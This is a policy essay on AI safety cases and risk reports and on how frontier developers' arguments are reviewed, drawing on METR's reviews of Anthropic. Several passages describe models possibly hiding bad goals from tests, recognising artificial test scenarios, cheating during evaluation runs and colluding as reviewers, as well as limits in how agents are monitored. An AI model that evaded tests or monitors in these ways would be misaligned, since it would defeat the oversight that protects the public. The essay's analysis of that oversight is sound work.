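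Events since January 2025 largely support his prediction. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for much the reason he gave, and its later six-week delay fits his forecast that companies would spend little time on safety delays. He has been less accurate about coordination. He wrote that hardly any company was publicly interested in it, but OpenAI and Anthropic now both call for industry-wide limits. His wider scepticism will stand until a company accepts a binding limit.

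The argument is also somewhat weaker for a looser limit. Greenblatt grants that safety cases for a 5 percent risk are more feasible, though he thinks they would still need SL5 security. He doubts they would change companies' decisions much. He thinks a company that believed it was causing a 5 percent existential risk each year would probably carry on, but that some would stop if they thought the risk was above 50 percent.

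Greenblatt's estimate concerns AI that surpasses human experts, so it doesn't count against safety cases for narrower dangers. A developer could write a sound case about whether novices can use a current system to make a weapon, and later fail his test for a system that surpasses experts.

### Whether writing the case harms judgement

In a later post, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt argues that staff who set out to show that a model is safe will reason badly. Their company will want the case to look as good as possible and, he expects, will go ahead even if they fail. He worries in particular about tests whose results could support a safety case if reassuring but wouldn't change anyone's plans if alarming.

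Barrett and colleagues accept that the people who write a safety case may engage in motivated reasoning, and compare them to a defence lawyer whose job is to argue for one side. They propose giving other people the job of finding flaws, so that the two sets of biases at least partly correct each other. They also list warning signs for the people writing the case. For instance, a team may choose an unusually hard test of a dangerous ability because it hopes the model will fail. The comparison with a court works only if the critics have comparable time, access and standing, and someone impartial decides. All of these may be missing in a company that has already announced a launch.

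Clymer's example of the contagious flaw is evidence that the exercise can also improve reasoning. He expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by researchers. But he was working out what a convincing case would need, not defending a product, so his experience is only weak evidence of how the exercise would affect a team under pressure to approve one. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical research on whether they are.

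### Estimating the risk openly

Greenblatt's alternative is a risk report. The company would gather all significant evidence about its current and near-future catastrophic risks, including security failures, cases of misaligned behaviour, departures from its own policies, and interviews with employees. The authors would present the strongest arguments on both sides and would not have to estimate the level of risk. Ideally they would be outsiders with access like an employee's. Because the report would cover the whole company and not one product, they could publish it without waiting for a launch.

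The main objection to a risk report, which Greenblatt raises himself, is that it no longer requires the developer to prove safety. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Missing evidence is a reason to stop if the developer has to prove safety, but a reason to continue if critics have to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should lie with developers, but he expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not be enough to make anyone act. He wants developers to say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and would consider including a safety case in the report for others to criticise.

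In the email exchange, Clymer prefers risk reports for now, because they take less work than safety cases and are easier to defend politically, especially in the United States, where people associate safety cases with slow regulation. An anonymous expert replies that developers want to release potentially unsafe systems, so they should have to argue that those systems are safe enough.

Anthropic's Risk Reports already combine the two approaches. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, as Greenblatt wants, and to assess the overall level of risk, which he considers optional. A commitment on deployment needs that assessment. A report without one may inform the public better than a weak safety case, but managers could accept every fact in it and still disagree about whether to release the model.

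A risk estimate can put the burden of proof back on a developer if the developer decides beforehand how to treat the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose it sets a limit of one in 10,000 a year, and its assessors conclude that the risk is probably one in 100,000 but could plausibly be one in 1,000. The developer would release the model if it compared its best guess with the limit, but not if it compared the upper end of the range. In the second case, its staff would have a reason to look for evidence that narrows the range. A developer could write a rule to use the upper end into its policy without claiming more precision than its assessors have.

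## Reviewing a safety case inside and outside the company

A fixed limit on the upper end of a risk estimate works only if the people who estimate the range do so honestly. They usually work for managers who want to release the model, so someone else has to check their work. Buhl and colleagues make deployment conditional on that check, but a developer could meet the condition with reviewers who lack the skill to find a fault or the freedom to report one.

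### What a reviewer looks for

A reviewer's main task is to find defeaters. METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments since August 2025, and its published criticisms are a good guide to where defeaters occur in arguments about frontier models.

Some defeaters are hazards that the safety case leaves out. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not do everything the company's researchers do. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a model could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. That alone might speed up AI progress enough to cause the dangers that worried Anthropic.

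In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on the report that Anthropic published in August, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader complaint about missing hazards. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe and argues that the risk from each is low. Mowshowitz objects that the company planned its defences with those eight in mind, so its success against them is little evidence that the risk from unlisted ones is low. He would give the exercise more weight if the eight were a sample that nobody had prepared for.

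A weak link between evidence and claim is harder to spot, because both may be true. In 2025 Anthropic cited Claude Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the text a model reads) as one sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that how easily people can trick a model is almost no evidence of how reliably it performs hard tasks.

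The writers of a safety case can also apply a claim beyond its scope. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and used this to justify trusting the results of its behavioural tests. METR mostly agreed with the claim but pointed out that recognising a test and behaving well in it might be a simple task, which the claim did not cover.

The reviewer also has to work out which evidence the conclusion depends on. METR asked Anthropic to identify the results that would have changed its conclusion if they had come out differently. A developer that cannot do this may have collected a lot of evidence without building an argument from it.

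#### Judging the case and judging the system

METR graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. It reserved "critical" for problems that would make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion, and has not yet used that grade in a final review. Yet in its review of the section on automated research, METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported Claude Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

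METR's approach makes sense for judging how dangerous a model is, but a commitment on deployment also needs a grade for whether the safety case establishes that the model is safe. The developer has the burden of proof, so a reviewer who believes the model is safe but finds that the case does not establish it should reject the case. Otherwise a developer could pass review with a poor argument whenever its reviewers were optimistic. After a rejection, the developer could use the reviewer's outside evidence to repair the case and resubmit it, which would also put the better argument on record.

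### Independence inside the company

Separate teams for writing and reviewing, as Buhl and colleagues propose, do not guarantee independent judgement, which depends on at least five conditions:

- **Reporting line.** Who can promote, reassign or dismiss the reviewer? A reviewer who answers to the manager responsible for the launch has more to lose by objecting than one who answers to the board.
- **Pay.** Does the reviewer gain from a release, for example through a bonus or shares? The red team in Clymer and colleagues' example earns more for raising the risk estimate, and a company could reward its reviewers in a similar way.
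- **Access.** Can the reviewer read the unredacted case and the raw results, use the model without its safeguards, and question the staff who ran the tests?
- **Time.** How long does the reviewer have between receiving the complete case and the decision? The clock should start again if the developer changes the model.
- **Power to block.** Can the company release the model over the reviewer's objection? If it can, does someone have to overrule the reviewer in writing?

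OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can reject their recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee is a check on leadership, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied. The committee is more independent than the advisory group, but its members do not work inside the company every day and depend heavily on what the staff tell them.

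At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make deployment decisions, and the Alignment Stress-Testing team has reviewed the sabotage reports. Anthropic (2025) published the team's review with its risk report and let technical employees across the company read the passages redacted from the public version. Publishing the review let outsiders see internal dissent, which a confidential committee does not allow. Staff can also ask informally about possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, through a channel that Anthropic made public in March 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust receives regular briefings, and since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

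Google DeepMind gives its reviewers the clearest power to block a model, because one at a Critical Capability Level needs their approval for general release. Its February 2025 framework named three internal bodies that might approve a response to an earlier warning: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A committee of senior managers may have the authority to stop a launch but lack the independence a reviewer needs.

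| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | Alignment Stress-Testing team, for its sabotage reports | Corporate governance bodies |
| Reporting line | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Company management; the Trust receives briefings | Company management |
| Access | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Unredacted risk report | Safety case |
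| Power to block | Recommends; leaders decide, and the board committee can delay a release | Comments; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Must find the case adequate before general release |

The table leaves out pay and time because the three companies differ less on them, or have published less about them. All three pay their internal reviewers, and many people at such firms receive part of their pay in shares. Reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 suggest that a schedule can easily weaken a review that looks strong on paper.

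The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, reaches a similar judgement about frameworks as a whole. It finds that the leading developers have fuller policies, but that these sometimes lack independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

Anthropic's August 2026 report also contains a review by its own model, Claude. According to Mowshowitz, who shares the concern, Claude warned that a developer that knows how it will measure alignment may end up training its models to do well on the measure. An AI reviewer can read 186 pages in minutes, but it cannot independently review an argument about whether models like it are trustworthy. METR has recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important checks, so that they are less likely to collude or miss the same problem, and have people verify the results.

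### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Most outside work on frontier models has consisted of testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as a way to confirm a developer's results, add independent methods and bring in missing expertise. OpenAI gives similar reasons in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and adds that outsiders protect against blind spots. Testers often have little time. Before GPT-5's release, the longest unbroken access any outside evaluator had to it was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

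Testers add evidence to a safety case, and reviewers judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion. METR's work on Anthropic's reports is the most detailed public example of outside review of a frontier developer's argument.

| Document | Period of review | What METR could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Agreed that the risk was low; three significant issues |
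| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; two major disagreements |
| Section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Internal review, survey questions, summary of other internal evidence | Agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate |

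#### The first review

In 2025 METR began by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that the company had not trained the model in ways that would make its written reasoning misleading. OpenAI's training guidelines also address this danger.

Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No one who had written or read the drafts had corrected the error before an outsider asked a precise question.

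Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it finished its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. METR also could not verify the company's estimates of the computing power used for different models. Those estimates supported the claim that the report applied to Claude Opus 4.1.

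Anthropic addressed many of METR's criticisms before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, some of them new. METR's main remaining disagreement was over whether the model could act on bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in writing. Reinforcement learning might have produced this habit, since Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught and so might have rewarded cheating it did not catch. METR considered this unlikely to create a serious risk in a model this limited. The same possibility would matter more in a safety case for a stronger model.

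#### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026 Anthropic's models were more capable, and METR's objections were more serious. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR rejected none of the report's main claims outright but was uncertain about the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though it had not checked both models in the same way.

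METR's other major objection was to Anthropic's evidence that the model was not too capable, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The history of that survey shows how much a reviewer can learn by going back to the raw material.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, and Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. In March, METR wrote that all five had then changed their minds, and worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. During the next review, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one, and METR's March review had repeated the mistake.

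The answers were weaker evidence than they seemed, even after this correction. The lowest option on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so fifteen employees who each put the chance at 40 percent would have produced the same result as fifteen who thought it impossible. Staff also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule a capability threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for a chance below 1 percent.

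Private information sometimes resolved METR's doubts, but it could also raise new ones. When METR raised concerns about the model's strong score on a test of completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, Anthropic disclosed that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the score, but it also made METR think it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

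#### What these reviews could not do

All three reviews concerned models that Anthropic had already released. METR said it would have been less confident in its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers deciding before release would lack that evidence and so have a weaker basis for approval, and METR suggests that for automated research it would have demanded much more information.

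Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text for sensitive material, and in the two reviews of 2026 it could veto publication altogether. It did not use the veto, and it let METR disclose that a review was under way, so the public might have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR, for its part, had no power to delay a model. It wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block them. Participating companies had no right to approve *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's industry-wide assessment, although METR cautions that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

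METR also reviewed only the areas where it had both the expertise and an invitation. It did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 report. In August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed, and raised its rating of the risk from known types of these weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the scale of the lapse in its title. A reviewer who read only the argument might well have missed this fault too, because finding it would have required checking whether the filters were running.

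The August report had no outside review because the Trust had not asked for one. Anthropic aims to have credible independent parties review its Risk Reports, but its plan is firmer for models that can automate research. For those, it says at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party" will review the reports. The company also warns that by then AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Reviewers who start only then will have to judge evidence that is already harder to trust, and they would do better if they had practised on earlier models and knew what the company's earlier records looked like.

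### Evaluators inside the company

An outside reviewer who works from documents depends on the company to know what is relevant and hand it over. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, which would give them a way around this problem. Such an evaluator could open the survey responses, look up the training records or check that a filter was running, without first having to suspect a problem.

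It is unclear whether evaluators have started work under either pledge. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations. Even if Apollo's six people had started on 16 November, the day OpenAI signed, their four months would run until mid-March 2027, so it is too early to say whether the arrangement has improved any decision. Anthropic had some experience of similar work before its pledge. METR's industry report includes findings from a red-team exercise at Anthropic, which a member of the company's staff initiated separately from METR's risk assessment. Such an exercise is useful, but it does not fulfil a promise of standing access.

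Each company could settle the question by publishing who the evaluators are, when they started, which systems they can access and what they may publish without permission. The last item matters most, because an evaluator who has full access but can't publish without permission can warn only the managers who may already have decided to deploy.

Evaluators who spend months working inside a company will come to like some of the staff, and an organisation that hopes for another contract may soften its criticism. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. Other evaluators may need the income. A developer could reduce this financial pressure by paying into a common fund that chooses the evaluators, or by having its board, rather than its product managers, decide whether to renew contracts.

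### Whether review catches faults in other industries

Developers who adopt safety cases borrow credibility from industries that have used them for decades, but those industries have a mixed record of reviewing them.

The Piper Alpha platform had no safety case when it exploded in 1988, but it had audits and government inspections. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that workers regularly departed from the permit system that should have told the night shift that a pump was unsafe to start. The operator's own audits had not found this. A government inspector had visited the platform only weeks before the disaster, but Cullen judged the inspection too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. He recommended safety cases and moving responsibility for offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which had an interest in oil production. His findings support giving reviewers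 independent reporting lines and enough time to examine operations properly, whatever form the safety document takes.

The loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft is a harder example for supporters of safety cases, because the aircraft had a safety case that an independent adviser had looked at. It caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, the research company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence accepted the result. Buhl and colleagues propose the same three roles.

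Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE Systems had left many hazards open or unclassified, and QinetiQ had given its support without properly checking the work. These failures stemmed from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

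METR's reasoning was partly similar when it relied on weeks of public use without a major incident. It did so openly, and mainly as evidence of what the model could not do, which ordinary use does reveal to some extent. But after four releases without a major incident, a developer writing its fifth safety case and the people reviewing it will find it easy to assume that the model is safe anyway.

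In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and overlook the rest. She would have engineers look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. A reviewer who starts from the finished case takes on part of the bias, because the writers have already chosen which hazards and evidence to present.

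Errors of reasoning also remain in the safety cases themselves. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by William Greenwell and colleagues, classifies the faulty reasoning found in safety arguments from real projects, including unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. Several of METR's criticisms fit these categories. Since the same mistakes recur, a company can give its reviewers a list of them to check against, as METR did with its assumptions. But a checklist would not have revealed the missing survey answer, which METR found only after asking for the details.

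#### Why the evidence on effectiveness is thin

Buhl and colleagues write that practitioners view safety cases favourably, citing Rinehart and colleagues (2017), but that empirical evidence is lacking, citing Habli and colleagues (2021). The practitioners' view deserves some weight because they see faults that engineers correct while preparing a case and that never appear in accident statistics. But many of them also write or review safety cases for a living, and few can know which accidents would have happened without a safety case.

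Better evidence is hard to obtain because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. Over thirty years it would expect three disasters without safety cases and one and a half with them. But if disasters occur independently, an industry without safety cases still has about a one in five chance of seeing no more than one in that time:

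e⁻³ × (1 + 3) ≈ 0.20

A good record after a new rule could therefore easily be luck. Companies also adopt safety cases at the same time as they get better equipment, new regulators and stricter training, often after a disaster that made everybody more careful.

AI developers could measure directly how well reviewers find faults, without waiting for a catastrophe. A company could plant known errors in a draft safety case, such as a miscounted survey or a filter that the test team has switched off, and record how many its reviewers find. Two teams could also review the same case separately. If they reported mostly different faults, many others would probably remain. These experiments would not establish that review prevents disasters, but they would let a company check a particular review team's ability before relying on it.

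### A rival case that the system is unsafe

One way to counter confirmation bias in a safety case is to have a second team argue that the system is dangerous. In a 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that decision-makers review such an argument, which they called a "risk case", alongside the safety case. The International AI Safety Report has since repeated the idea. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers have already considered risk cases, and that authorities including the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them. They add that the designers of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

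Their last point weakens the objection. Haddon-Cave had recommended making safety cases shorter, having the people responsible for the equipment write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that everyone would concentrate on danger. A ministry can reject that proposal and still see value in a separate team that looks for flaws in a conventional safety case.

Feakins and colleagues' account of good practice suggests a better reason for doubt. A proper safety case is already built on the search for hazards, and handing that search to a rival team might encourage the writers to leave the awkward questions to someone else. This reason is persuasive in an industry where engineers start the case at the design stage, but weaker for AI developers, who have mostly written their arguments after building the model and have had less opportunity to learn from hazards along the way.

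A rival case can also mislead decision-makers. If its writers have two weeks and no access to the training records, they will produce a weak critique, and the safety case will look stronger for having withstood it. Decision-makers may also start to compare the two documents and side with the more convincing one, which would remove the burden of proof from the developer.

The idea is therefore worth keeping as a method of review, but not as a second verdict. A few people with the same access as the safety case's writers could spend the review period building the most plausible account of how the model causes a catastrophe. The writers would then have to answer each step of that account in the safety case. Any step they could not answer would be a defeater, even if the account as a whole was unconvincing.

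### How many people this would take

Developers have published little about how many people write and review their safety arguments, so any estimate has to use neighbouring figures. METR's first review lasted about ten weeks and involved what it called a small team. If a developer needed six reviewers for ten weeks on each safety case, and wrote four major cases a year, the work would come to

6 × 10 × 4 = 240 person-weeks

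which is between five and six full-time people at 44 working weeks a year. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI gives a higher figure. Six people for four months is 24 person-months, spent mostly on whether models could covertly work against their developers. A developer that examined four fields in that depth twice a year would need 192 person-months, or 16 full-time reviewers.

Writers would need more time than reviewers, because they also have to design and run tests. If they need twice as much, the total is roughly 16 to 48 people. These assumptions are rough, but even 48 people is a small number for companies that employ thousands, so a leading developer cannot plausibly claim that it lacks the money.

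Finding people with the right skills will be harder. Judging by the faults in Anthropic's reports, a review team needs someone who understands training well enough to ask what a model learned to conceal, and someone trained in experimental design who will read a survey form before trusting its results. It also needs specialists in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research would be automated before work in such fields. An engineer from an industry with long experience of safety cases could check the structure of the argument, and a security engineer could check that the safeguards it describes are switched on.

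Many of the specialists who could review a safety case already work for the developers, and someone who designed a safeguard is poorly placed to review it. Developers could lend each other reviewers, but they would hesitate to share unreleased models with rivals. Outside organisations also have limited staff, and the same few keep appearing in the agreements that companies announce.

Time limits these reviews more than the cost of staffing them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later, in February 2026, so a review as long as METR's first would have taken up the whole interval. Adding reviewers shortens the work only up to a point, because they all have to wait for answers from the same busy staff at the developer. A developer that wants both thorough reviews and frequent releases would have to give reviewers access from the start of training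 and let them follow the safety case as it is developed.

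## Sharing a safety case with governments, outside experts and the public

Reviewers who follow a safety case from the start of training see it while the developer can still change its plans. Most other outsiders see a version only after the model is on sale, if they see one at all. Buhl and colleagues recommend sharing safety cases with governments above all, and ask developers to consider giving versions to companies that build on their models, outside researchers and the public. Developers could follow this advice and still differ widely in who receives the case, how much of it they receive and when.

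### Who receives the case, how much and when

People who receive a safety case before the deployment decision can object in time to change that decision. If they receive it at release, they can decide whether and how to use the model. After release, they can only press the developer to add a safeguard, withdraw the model or do better next time.

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, five days after releasing the model. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release. By then the reviewers had received a revised report, dated 3 March, and they expected Anthropic to update the public version to match, so for a time the public had only the earlier version.

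A developer can also disclose a model's risks before releasing it. In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic revealed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outsiders could comment on Model 2 before any public release, but probably too late to affect its use inside the company, because Anthropic has to cover unreleased models in its reports only once staff are using them. The report described the situation as of 15 July, 30 days earlier, the longest delay Anthropic's policy allows. Mowshowitz remarked that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year before but now seems long.

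Different audiences also need different parts of the case.

| Audience | What it needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Full text, before the decision | Compare claims with secret intelligence, prepare defences, warn the developer |
| Contracted reviewers | Full text and raw evidence, before the decision | Look for defeaters and report them |
| Business customers | Scope and assumptions, at release and after each change | Keep their products within the conditions the case covers |
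| Public and independent researchers | The argument without dangerous details, at release | Dispute the reasoning and the accepted level of risk |

Governments can use safety cases even without the power to block a model. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start by requiring companies to submit their cases, with no authority to penalise them or restrict deployment. Its staff would learn how the leading companies manage risk, which would help them write rules for less advanced systems. They would also gain practice in reviewing cases before the government decided whether it needed stronger powers. The regulator would have to store the cases securely, since a collection from several companies would be an attractive target for spies.

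Some information is useful to a government well before a safety case is finished. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that companies disclose the expected dates of a training run, its computing power, the capability they expect and the evaluators they have engaged. Evaluators could then plan their work, and a government could later check whether the evaluators got the weeks of testing the company had announced.

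Business customers can unknowingly use a model in ways its safety case does not cover. For example, a safety case might assume that a person approves every purchase or deletion the model proposes, while a customer builds a product in which a second AI model gives the approval. The safety case would not cover that product. To avoid this mistake, the customer needs to know the safety case's assumptions but does not need the red team's transcripts.

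Members of the public bear the risk but cannot check most of the evidence. The developer's experts cannot decide for them how much risk they should accept, so the public needs to see the safety case's top claim and the reasons for it.

A developer can share a safety case in full, redact it or summarise it. A redacted case keeps its structure, so a reader can see where material supporting a particular claim has been removed and ask about it. Someone who reads only a summary cannot tell what the developer left out. But safety cases can be long and technical, and a summary is easier to read, so a developer might reasonably publish both a redacted case and a summary.

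### Reasons for withholding parts of a case

Developers have good reasons to keep some of a safety case secret. Each reason justifies withholding only certain parts, and the developer can usually publish its argument without those parts.

The strongest reason to withhold parts of a safety case is to keep dangerous details from attackers. In the safeguards case that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer would have to withhold the harmful requests that experts wrote for the red team, the answers the red team obtained, and any unpatched jailbreaks. It could still publish the number of requests, their writers' qualifications, how long the red team took to get past the safeguards, and the calculation that turned those times into an estimate of harm.

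The claim that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold along only one pathway is harder to publish. Naming the pathway might show attackers where the assistant would help them most. If the developer does not name it, public readers cannot look for other pathways the developer missed, and safety cases often overlook hazards. Someone with the right expertise and security clearance has to check the claim for the public, and the developer should name the organisation that did so.

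Security is a good reason for a company to withhold the details of its defences. Belfield suggests that a company state publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached and what steps it has taken. This would keep the details secret, but the public would see the company's conclusion without the argument for it.

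Anthropic found a better compromise when disclosing how it monitors its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long appendix on how it monitors the models' work inside the company, with a section on the limitations. The report states that the monitoring does not cover all the work AI agents do, and that researchers review about 50 flagged cases a week by hand. Anthropic withheld the specific ways someone could switch the monitoring off, explaining that it wanted to keep them out of search engines and AI training data.

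If a public safety case enters a future model's training data, the model might learn how its developer tests and monitors it. This concern, which has no equivalent in older industries, could justify withholding a great deal, including the design of tests meant to tempt a model into misbehaving, but it does not justify withholding the results. A developer can publish how often its monitors missed misbehaviour that staff had planted without describing what the monitors look for.

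A safety case can depend on trade secrets. For example, whether a developer can trust a model's written reasoning depends on how it trained the model, and companies guard their training methods closely. Often a less precise statement would support the same claim. For example, if a safety case for one model also covers its successor because the developer added little training, the developer can say that it added less than 10 percent without revealing the total.

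According to Belfield, the length of a training run, the computing power and the size of the dataset should together be consistent with the capability that the company expects. A government that has all four can ask questions if they do not fit, but outsiders lose this check when a company hides its figures. He adds that companies already hold this information, so compiling it costs little compared with the training run itself. Giving it to the public or to a government, unlike giving it privately to selected rivals, should not raise problems under competition law.

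Developers damage a safety case most when they withhold parts of it to limit their legal exposure. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators could use a case after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent. The most incriminating passages would be those in which the developer admits a weakness and explains why it went ahead anyway. Reviewers need these passages more than any others, and an argument published without its known weaknesses is misleading. Secrecy also gives the company limited protection, because a court can often order it to produce internal documents. But staff who fear a lawsuit may stop writing the weaknesses down, which would be worse than keeping them from the public. To avoid this, a company could give the full list to a government institute in confidence and describe the weaknesses in general terms in the public version.

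Anthropic's policy contains a useful test of whether a developer has removed too much from a report. A report is "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. Any developer could apply this test to a public safety case. However, Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a significantly redacted report only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI calls a very high bar. For a less capable model, Anthropic can publish a significantly redacted report as long as it discloses each redaction, and it only aims to explain them.

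### What developers publish

#### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning about risk than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The public version of the August 2026 report keeps the structure of the argument about misaligned models, which has eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company's list of threats is sufficient. A reader who doubts that the list is sufficient can see which part of the argument this weakens.

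Anthropic has removed little from its reports by volume. It cut five passages from the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists them among the evidence its reviewers had seen. Anthropic removed an entire appendix from its February 2026 Risk Report, including the title, so the table of contents does not reveal the subject. It also withheld one whole incident from the August report, which The Next Web treats as one of three matters that would have to be cleared up before outsiders could judge the report. Withholding a single incident can matter more than withholding many pages of technical detail, because the incident may be evidence that a safeguard failed.

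Anthropic promises to give the full text of each final report to at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. It also sends the report to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees can compare the version they receive with the public version and complain if they think the public one is misleading. This is a real check, although it relies on people who work for Anthropic, many of whom own shares in it.

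Outside reviewers have also been able to judge some of the redactions. METR (2025) received both versions of the first sabotage report and found that, on balance, Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions. METR also reviewed one section of the August 2026 report, two months after it appeared. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on the internal version of the report.

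Anthropic could veto METR's October review and redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Anthropic's policy describes better terms for the outside reviews it requires. Those reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. They should also comment on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them relate to a disagreement with Anthropic. METR agreed to the October review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expects different terms in future.

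METR addresses the doubt that redactions create by publishing a short statement of what the company was allowed to remove and whether any removal affected the conclusions. In its industry-wide assessment, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions beyond what it had noted in the text. The terms were still generous to the companies, because each could have withdrawn without METR announcing it.

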